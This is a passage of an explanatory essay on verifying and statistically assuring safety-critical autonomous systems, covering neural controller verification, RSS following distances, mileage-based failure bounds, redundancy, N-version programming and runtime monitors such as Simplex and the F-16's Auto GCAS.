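For example, an aircraft between 2.00 and 2.17 metres from the centre line might be heading away from it at an angle of 4 to 4.5 degrees. At 5 metres per second, it will be between 2.35 and 2.56 metres from the line after one second. That range is wider than a cell, so the analysis has to include every position in two or three cells.

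The analysis guaranteed that the aircraft would stay on the runway from any starting position if its initial heading error was reasonably small. If the error was below 10 degrees, the aircraft would reach a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there. The analysis was inconclusive for some starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

Later studies refined the method. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analyses several control steps together. This avoids some of the looseness from enlarging the set at every step, but makes the network larger and adds two inputs per step. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) extends the analysis beyond a controller that acts exactly once a second.

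All these guarantees depend on the generator, which learned from 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. The team left other weather and times of day for future work. They also excluded extreme values of the two extra numbers because these often produced unrealistic images. To check the generator, they measured how far each training image was from the closest image it could produce. Most were close but not identical, so the proof doesn't strictly cover even the training images. This check also can't show how the controller would respond to a wet runway at dusk, because the training data contained no such images.

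### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids the problem of images by starting from distances and speeds. When one car follows another, the minimum gap is the rear car's worst-case stopping distance minus the front car's shortest possible one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this gap is enough by considering the worst case, where the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped, and they only need to show that some gap remains at that point. The worst case covers everything the front car is allowed to do, so the rear car doesn't have to predict the other driver's intentions, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out.

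Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the front car at 15. The rear car takes half a second to respond, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 6. The front car can brake at 8. The required gap is

10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 14.06 = 32.9 metres.

If the rear car's sensors wrongly measure the front car's speed as 18 metres per second, the last term becomes 20.25 and the software accepts a gap of 26.8 metres. In the worst case, the rear car then hits the stationary front car at about 19 mph, even though the formula and its proof are correct. If the sensors miss the front car, the software does not calculate a gap.

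The proof also assumes that the rear car can brake as hard as the formula requires, which may not be possible on ice, and that other drivers stay within their limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies RSS separately for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane. Approaching cars share responsibility for avoiding a collision. The required distance allows for both drivers' reaction times, but it may not be enough if the oncoming driver never brakes.

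### The case for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want developers to provide guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen;
- a verifier, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

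The TaxiNet study fits this description. Its world model consists of the generator and the equations of motion, its specification is that the aircraft stays on the runway, and its verifier is the program that bounds the steering angles.

A guarantee's main attraction is that it covers everything the model allows, while tests cover only the cases somebody tries. The model can leave out parts of the world that don't affect the guarantee. A taxiing model can ignore the passengers' luggage, as long as it includes everything relevant to leaving the runway. Where the designers are unsure, Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to allow for more than can really happen, if feasible. An RSS designer who doesn't know how hard the front car can brake could assume very hard braking. The gap between the cars would be longer than necessary, but the proof would hold for more cars.

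A model that allows for too many possibilities may rule out every useful system. For example, an RSS gap that allows for the front car stopping instantly is too long for normal traffic.

### Objections to the world model

The most serious objection is that nobody can prove that a world model matches the world. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observations, memory or predicted motion can lead to unsafe decisions. For example, a model of pedestrians could be right 99.99% of the time and wrong only about people who fall over in the road. A safety proof based on that model would fail when the car needed to stop for one of them.

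*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models that engineers can analyse formally, and cites research in which the error of a simplified model can be measured. A verifier could then allow for an error of known size. But if the measurement comes from recorded data, it applies only to conditions like those in the recordings. The guarantee would then depend partly on sampling, which formal verification was supposed to avoid.

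The objection is weaker when the model is simple and well tested. Engineers understand how an aircraft's wheels steer it much better than they understand everything its camera might see, so some designs back up a complicated controller with a small verified one.

### Specifications, arithmetic and hardware

A system can meet its specification and still be dangerous. The taxiing aircraft could stay on the runway and hit a maintenance truck, because the property covers only the runway's edges. Engineers noticed the error in property 2 of ACAS Xu because the tool produced counterexamples. A property that is too weak is harder to notice, because the tool reports success.

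A more technical objection is that proofs usually concern exact numbers, while computers round numbers to limited precision. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network may therefore produce slightly different outputs on two processors that add the same numbers in different orders.

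The verifier's own calculations are also subject to rounding error. Guy Katz and colleagues checked Reluplex's accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result. The 2026 competition ran every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment, but Ladner and colleagues note that a borderline case could still change from valid to invalid depending on the details of the calculation. Engineers can largely deal with this by leaving a margin. If rounding can change the drone's correction by at most 0.01 degrees, they can prove a limit of 1.49 degrees instead of 1.5. They can establish how large the margin must be with a tool that tracks its own rounding errors.

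Faulty hardware can also invalidate a proof, by changing the network after engineers have verified it. A flipped bit like the one suspected on the JetBlue A320 could change one of the network's stored numbers. In principle, engineers could repeat the proof for every possible flip. The ACAS Xu networks occupy up to 24 million bits, so at two seconds per proof this would take about a year and a half of computing for one property, and it would not cover two flips at once. Memory that detects and corrects errors is a more practical defence.

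### Failures that remain

A valid proof rules out every failure that would violate the stated property under the stated assumptions, including failures too rare to appear in any simulation. Attempting such a proof might have exposed the design fault behind Qantas Flight 72, which could be triggered only by false readings with a particular timing. The analysts would have had to consider every possible timing of false readings from one unit and require that no such sequence could pitch the aircraft down. A proof about two aircraft could not have revealed the ACAS X coordination problem that was found by stress testing, because that problem involves three aircraft.

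If a system violates a property it was validly proved to have, at least one of the proof's assumptions must have been false. The probability of a violation therefore can't exceed the probability that some assumption fails. Suppose a car follows RSS perfectly, other drivers exceed the assumed limits once per 100,000 hours, and the car's sensors make a dangerous error once per 10,000 hours. The proof then guarantees only that the car violates the RSS property at most about 11 times per 100,000 hours. The real rate may be much lower, because most errors happen when there is room to spare, but the proof doesn't establish how much lower. Engineers also have to estimate the two rates in the calculation by observing sensors and drivers on real roads, because the proof doesn't provide them.

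## What failure-free operation can show

Engineers who observe a fairly safe system often see no failures. They can still calculate the highest failure rate that would be plausible given the distance driven without a failure. This is more useful than dividing zero failures by that distance, which gives a failure rate of zero that is not credible.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. As in the constant-rate model, the chance of n trials without a failure is close to exp(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. If p were greater than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound on p, and this shortcut is known as the rule of three.

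The truck software that Warner and colleagues tested had no collisions in 2,000 randomly sampled cut-ins. The upper bound on its collision rate under that noise model is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, about one collision in 670 cut-ins. A truck that met ten such cut-ins a day could collide about every two months without exceeding that bound.

For the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours without one, or 342,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. If those aircraft flew for their 30-year lives without a catastrophic failure, the upper bound on their failure rate would still be 33 times the limit.

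A failure during the test raises the bound. The 3 becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so after a single failure the operator needs 58% more exposure to make the same claim.

A 95% confidence bound means that a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't give the chance that a system that passes is good enough. Suppose 1,000 drone designs take a test of this kind, and 990 have a failure rate exactly at the limit while ten are almost perfect. About 50 of the 990 poor designs will pass by luck, along with all ten good ones, so five in six of the designs that pass will be poor. The test can't correct for this because its result doesn't take into account what was known about the designs beforehand.

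### How many miles?

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet of 55 vehicles had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

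Measuring the rate takes much longer, because precision depends on the number of failures observed. Estimating it to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as dangerous as human drivers. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a fleet has an even chance of demonstrating it after 5 billion miles and an 80% chance after 11 billion. If they are only 5% safer, an 80% chance requires 215 billion miles.

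Injuries and crashes are more common, so the distances are shorter:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement (80% chance) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

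The injury and crash results are now mainly of historical interest. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, which is more than any distance in the last two columns. It added 50 million miles in the preceding three months, so it probably passed 275 million in July. Reaching 8.8 billion would take another 43 years at the same pace, or between five and six years if Waymo's annual mileage doubled every year.

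To show that it matches the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, or 435 million miles with one death. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could prove before release, whereas Waymo has been accumulating miles while carrying paying passengers.

The figure of 275 million miles depends on the death rate used and on whether deaths or crashes are counted. With the 2024 rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, it falls to 250 million. The blog Driverless Future counts fatal crashes instead of deaths and gets 291 million. Counting crashes fits the model better, because the model assumes independent events and deaths in the same crash are not independent.

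*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the mileage models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo use a Gaussian approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters little for the 20% improvement, since a fleet would expect about 43 deaths in 5 billion miles. For a car that is 90% safer than human drivers, however, the same formula gives an even chance of showing that it is safer after only 31 million miles. Even with no deaths in that distance, the rule of three allows a death rate up to nine times the human one, so the fleet would need at least 275 million miles.

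### Debugging towards one in a billion

For flight software, the gap between feasible testing and the target is much larger. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours. If ten copies ran continuously, the first failure would take an average of 114,000 years to appear, and with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years.

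Reliability growth models extrapolate from how software improves as engineers remove its bugs, but reaching the target can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried one such model on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each further fix would cut the failure probability to about a quarter. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

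The model doesn't help, because engineers first find the bugs that often cause failures, leaving those that rarely do. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows this pattern in a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

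Testing faster than real time is more promising now than it was in 1993. If a simulator ran a thousand times faster than the real system, 342 copies could complete 3 billion simulated hours in a year. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which revisits their earlier paper, points out that doubts about the testing equipment matter more with this kind of testing.

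### An even chance of another *t* hours

Littlewood and Strigini's best-known result concerns someone who knows almost nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Suppose this person initially considers every constant failure rate λ equally plausible. A clean record has probability exp(−λt₀), so it makes high rates less plausible than low ones. Averaging the chance of survival over the remaining possibilities gives

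P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 99.9% chance of running one more hour without failure, a 91% chance of running another 100, a 50% chance of running another 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of running another million. An observer would have to watch the system run for a billion hours without failure before giving it a 50% chance of running another billion.

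Engineers rarely start from such ignorance, so Littlewood and Strigini consider what might justify a stronger belief, such as the record of the development method. If a method had met its reliability target in all ten previous projects, and nothing else was known, the chance of success in the next would be 11/12. The remaining 8% chance of missing the target is far too high when a failure could be catastrophic, and the new project might differ from the old ones. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply only to a description of the system and its surroundings. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one kind alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expected even this combined confidence to fall several orders of magnitude short for the strictest targets.

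Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. They were rejecting the view of some later writers that the paper had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all.

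If nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, regulators may have to rely on other evidence, but it doesn't follow that this evidence establishes the rate. Others have therefore gone too far in using the inability to demonstrate such a rate to defend certifying aircraft software without one, as regulators do under DO-178C. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a probability even when it is disappointing, because it shows how little confidence the evidence supports.

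### The worst prior consistent with the evidence

A prior distribution assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins. Most engineers could not defend a complete prior, but they might be able to defend a single statement, such as "we are 80% sure that this drone will crash less than once per 100,000 hours". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after testing.

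Suppose the engineers want to claim that the drone crashes no more than once per 10,000 hours. The worst prior puts the whole 80% at exactly one crash per 100,000 hours, because a clean record supports that rate less than it supports any lower one. The other 20% could be anywhere above that. If it were at one crash per 1,000 hours, a long clean record would almost rule it out. If it were between one per 100,000 and one per 10,000, the claim would still be true. The worst prior therefore puts the 20% just above one per 10,000, because a clean record does less to rule out that rate than any higher one, and the claim is already false there.

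The engineers now have to distinguish between only two failure rates. Their initial odds in favour of the better one are 4 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A clean record of t hours multiplies the odds by

exp(−t/100,000) / exp(−t/10,000) = exp(0.00009t).

The odds must rise by a factor of 4.75, which takes ln(4.75)/0.00009, or about 17,300 failure-free hours. The rule of three would require 30,000. If the engineers had been only 20% sure at the start, they would need 48,100 hours.

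Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied this method to Kalra and Paddock's question (*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 2019). They imagined a company that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. If the company is 90% sure before road testing that it has succeeded, it needs 69 million miles without a death to show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, but if it is only 10% sure, it needs 476 million. By the same formula, a company that is about 50% sure needs 275 million miles, which matches Kalra and Paddock's figure.

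The result depends heavily on that initial belief. A company that was already 95% sure would need no miles, so companies have an incentive to exaggerate their confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on simple safety subsystems that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They admit that nobody has solved the problem of justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want. In a follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues similarly conclude that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design supports strong expectations of safety.

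Even so, ignoring all prior evidence would be unrealistic. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, one of the researchers behind this work argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. Under this method, however far the cars drive without a death, the company cannot claim that they are more than 100 times safer than human drivers, because its initial belief gave no reason to expect that.

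A death during testing can make the method require far more miles than the alternatives. To show a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the company that was 90% sure would need 3.9 billion miles, while someone who initially considered all rates equally plausible would need 1.15 billion. The company needs more because the worst prior now puts the 90% at the lowest rate the researchers thought possible, one death per million billion miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the true rate is higher. If the researchers had set the lowest possible rate ten times lower, the company would need another 560 million miles, though this choice has no effect when nobody dies.

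### Weather, batches and missing reports

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the record. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, 1% of them in heavy rain. Only 2.75 million of those miles are evidence about heavy rain, so the bound on the death rate in those conditions is 100 times higher than the overall bound. If the operator moved the fleet to a rainier city, the overall bound would no longer apply.

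A large total of driving time may also cover few conditions. Four thousand cars driving for one day log as much time as one car driving for 11 years, but in only one day's weather. Failures that arrive in batches, as in the earlier map-update example, create a similar problem. A clean record limits the rate of bad updates to 3/n, but if each bad update causes ten crashes, the crash rate could be as high as 30/n. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors don't have to assume independence, but they still need to consider how strongly failures might be linked.

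A clean record also has to be complete. If an operator records only half of its failures, zero recorded failures in n miles gives a bound of 6/n on the failure rate. Outsiders also need to know the mileage. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, but other companies do not have to disclose comparable figures. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which conducted the study, said current data collection is not good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets expand.

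No real record meets all these conditions. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out that the calculations are still useful for exposing exaggerated claims. If a record is too short to support a claim even assuming that nothing changes and every mile is relevant, it can't support the claim without those assumptions.

### After an update

Software updates are the hardest condition to handle because developers keep changing the system they are trying to measure. Strictly, each new version starts with no record. If a fleet drove 50 million miles a quarter and received an update every month, each version would accumulate about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound for one version would be about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

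There can be reason to discard the old record after an update, even though most updates are small and meant to improve safety. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a system. They think confidence in a fix comes from running the software for a long time without seeing a failure from it. The A320 software standard that regulators banned in 2025 may be an example of a bad fix, if Daniels is right that the update introduced the weakness.

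A trend across earlier versions can't establish how reliable the latest one is. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's test data, which contained 528 disengagements (when a human driver took over). After they corrected the models for past prediction errors, the most accurate ones predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Such predictions are useful for planning tests, but if the latest update had broken something, the predictions would not reflect it until the next failure. Fewer disengagements also don't necessarily mean safer cars, because safety drivers who trust the software may become slower to intervene.

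Engineers can carry over some confidence from the old version if they have good reason to believe that the update made nothing worse. Suppose they are 95% sure, in the Bayesian sense, that the old version met its target, and 90% sure that the new version is at least as safe. Their doubts add up to at most 15%, so they can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the target. After ten such updates with no further evidence, the doubts could add up to more than 100%, so the old record would no longer support any minimum level of confidence. If they were 99% sure about each update, they could still be at least 85% sure after ten.

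The 2025 paper *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* cites several attempts to make such reasoning more precise, including methods for replacing a system with one that engineers think is better, and for combining old operating evidence with a prior belief that the software contains no faults.

Evidence that does not concern the changed software is more likely to still apply after an update. Records of how often cars meet an overturned lorry remain valid, though engineers must retest how the car responds to one. Hardware failure rates also carry over if the hardware and its workload stay the same. The record of a separate emergency-braking system remains relevant, but with a new planner the system might activate more often or in different situations. Engineers can check the changed parts by rerunning old failures and comparing the two versions in simulation,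 as Lee and colleagues did with ACAS X and TCAS.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A fleet with no collisions may still have hundreds of near misses, which contain information that the rule of three ignores. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records, offers a way to use them. Under fairly general conditions, measurements above a high threshold exceed it by amounts that approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

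P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape parameter ξ determines how quickly extreme values become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ).

Suppose a car drives a million miles without a collision but comes within one second of one 400 times. The excess is how far the time margin falls below one second, so a collision is an excess of one full second. If the average excess is 0.15 seconds, the estimated collision rate depends on the shape as follows:

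| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes a collision | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.009% | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.39% | 1.6 |

With 400 near misses, the estimate of ξ typically has an error of about 0.05. If the best estimate is zero, values from −0.1 to 0.1 are plausible, and the collision rate could be between 0.04 and 1.6 per million miles. This range is wide, but the rule of three alone would allow a rate of up to 3 per million miles and would not estimate it.

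The extrapolation works only if collisions are more extreme versions of the same events as the near misses. This is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but much less so for one whose software doesn't recognise an overturned lorry. That car may hit the first overturned lorry it meets at full speed, without any related near misses beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini note that software failures tend to come from specific combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. Near-miss records can also omit the most dangerous cases. If the data come from the car's own sensors, they will not include a pedestrian the car narrowly missed but never detected.

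## Redundancy and runtime monitors

No operator can drive or fly long enough to demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours, but an operator might demonstrate one per 10,000 hours for each of two separate channels. A channel is a chain of sensors and software that can do the job alone. If the system fails only when both channels fail, and their failures are independent, its probability of failure is the product of theirs. Most disputes about redundancy are about whether the failures are independent.

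### Shared causes

Suppose each channel has a probability p of 10⁻⁴ of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻⁸. The beta-factor model allows for common-cause failures, in which one event or shared flaw defeats both. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures also defeat the other channel and that the rest are independent. The probability that both fail is then

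[(1 − β)p]² + βp.

If β is 1%, the first term is about 10⁻⁸ and the second is 10⁻⁶. The second term dominates, so the pair fails about 100 times as often as the simple product suggests. The model also shows which improvements would help:

| Design | Probability that all channels fail in an hour |
|---|---|
| Two channels, no shared causes | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Two channels, β = 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three channels, with the same 1% defeating all three | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
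| Two channels, each ten times as reliable, β = 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two channels, β = 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

A third channel adds almost no protection, because the shared causes disable it too. Separate power supplies and wiring can reduce β, the fraction of channel failures that are shared, but it is hard to show that they have reduced it enough. By the rule of three, engineers would need to see 300 channel failures, none of them shared, to show with 95% confidence that β is below 1%. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours of operation.

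### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Two copies of the same program have the same design faults, so β can be close to 100% for software. N-version programming is meant to avoid this by having separate teams write programs from one specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

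The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases, but this happened in 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

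Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance, and said that their own study had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had not tested for independence, and that different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs that reached the same conclusion as theirs. That study used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. This answers the objection well on independence, but nobody had measured how much a better process would reduce shared failures.

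Voting still helped. The average failure rate for groups of three programs was 0.00004, about 18 times lower than for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640-fold.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them.

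Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Without it, the single-program average is 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting one bad program that longer testing might have caught.

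### Why separate teams fail together

A theory that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two teams working separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

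The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 99.9% of inputs never cause a failure and the other 0.1% each cause a tenth of all programs to fail. The average failure probability is 10⁻⁴, but the probability that two programs fail together is 10⁻⁵, which is 1,000 times the 10⁻⁸ expected if they failed independently.

If the two channels work differently, each has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. This covariance can be small, or even negative if the inputs that are hard for one channel are easy for the other. Designers therefore gain more from channels that tend to fail on different inputs than from only keeping the development teams separate.

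### Camera, radar and lidar

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) have different physical weaknesses. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. The company plans to combine both systems in its production vehicles. It says it can validate each system with tens of thousands of hours of data, whereas a system that merges all the sensor data first would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update.

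The saving comes from multiplication. If each system makes a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will do so in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. (The unit of time matters here. Brief errors would overlap less often than this, while errors that last all day, perhaps because of a dirty sensor, would overlap more often.)

An article carried by MacSurfer calls independence between the two systems a big and doubtful assumption. If 1% of the errors have a shared cause, the systems will fail together about once in 3 million hours. A claim of one joint failure in a billion hours holds only if no more than about one error in 33,000 is shared. A 30,000-hour test would contain about one error from each system, too few to estimate how often they coincide. Showing directly that joint failures are that rare would take 3 billion failure-free hours, so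 Mobileye's smaller data requirement depends on engineering arguments about the sensors.

Those arguments have some merit. Mobileye's model allows joint errors to be c times as frequent as they would be if the sensors' errors were independent. Its engineers expect c to be modest because radar works in bad weather but may react to irrelevant metal objects, whereas cameras struggle in bad weather but are less prone to that mistake. Fog may make a camera miss a real object but make a lidar report one that isn't there. In the example with 1% shared errors, however, c is 300. An object that is hard for every sensor to detect, such as a dark, low, non-metallic object in heavy rain, could make joint errors that frequent.

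Designers must also decide what to do when channels disagree. The following table assumes independent channels, each with a 10⁻⁴ chance of missing a hazard and a 10⁻⁴ chance of a false alarm:

| Rule for braking | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Both of two channels | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Any two of three channels | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

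Voting among three channels is the only one of these rules that reduces both errors. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives without constant human supervision in some conditions, uses a version of it. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the car normally follows a comfortable path based on all its sensors, but switches to a safe fallback path if the comfortable one violates safety limits calculated from at least two sensor channels. Each channel must still meet its original integrity standard, so developers cannot use redundancy to justify a poorer channel. Mobileye has also moved towards combining a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025), a failure would then have to involve at least two subsystems.

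### A simple controller behind a complex one

Redundant channels can differ in capability. In the Simplex design, a complex controller drives or flies the vehicle most of the time, while a simpler, trusted controller only has to keep it safe. A runtime monitor switches to the trusted controller when the vehicle is close to violating a safety condition. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes a similar arrangement for cars. The normal path includes comfort functions and has no special safety rating, while the safety path has less functionality but meets the highest automotive integrity level.

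This lets developers use a neural network that they cannot fully verify, provided that they can verify the much simpler monitor and trusted controller.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) towards a stopped lorry, and the complex controller has mistaken the lorry for a harmless bridge. The monitor uses a separate radar and checks the gap every 0.1 seconds. The trusted controller can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 metres, to stop. The car may travel for 0.1 seconds before the next check and another 0.4 seconds before the brakes take hold, which adds 10 metres. The monitor must therefore switch to the trusted controller once the gap is below 43.3 metres.

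1. At 44 metres, the gap is still above the limit, so the complex controller keeps control and holds its speed.
2. At the next check, the gap is 42 metres. The monitor cuts off the complex controller and gives control to the trusted one.
3. The brakes take hold 0.4 seconds later, with 34 metres left.
4. The car stops 0.7 metres from the lorry.

If the designers had left out the delays and set the limit at 33.3 metres, the car would have started braking no more than 25.3 metres from the lorry and hit it at 22 mph or more. The monitor must switch while the trusted controller can still recover, because once a collision looks certain, switching can only reduce the damage. The designers therefore need to know what that controller can do. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the limit should be 60 metres, and switching at 42 metres would lead to a collision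 at about 25 mph.

Switching to the fallback earlier leaves more room for error but interrupts more journeys that would have ended safely. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares several of these architectures, lists sensitivity to false alarms and limited fallback capability among their weaknesses. The fallback also has to be safe in the situation that triggered it. Cruise's robotaxi was moving to a safer position when it dragged the pedestrian. An aircraft cannot simply stop, so its trusted controller has to keep it flying.

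### The F-16's last-instant recovery

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is a runtime monitor with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), flying a controllable aircraft into the ground is the most common cause of losses and deaths in fighters. Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground. If a collision is imminent, it starts a recovery at the last instant. Asia Times reports that it returns control to the pilot at a safe altitude.

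The last moment at which a recovery can begin depends on how the aircraft is flying. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres if it takes one second to roll its wings level. If it then pulls up with a constant centripetal acceleration of 4 g, it follows an arc with a radius of about 1,590 metres and loses another 214 metres. The recovery must therefore begin at least 340 metres above the ground. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it must begin at about 1,000 metres. A fixed height limit would either trigger recovery too late in steep dives or interrupt harmless shallow ones.

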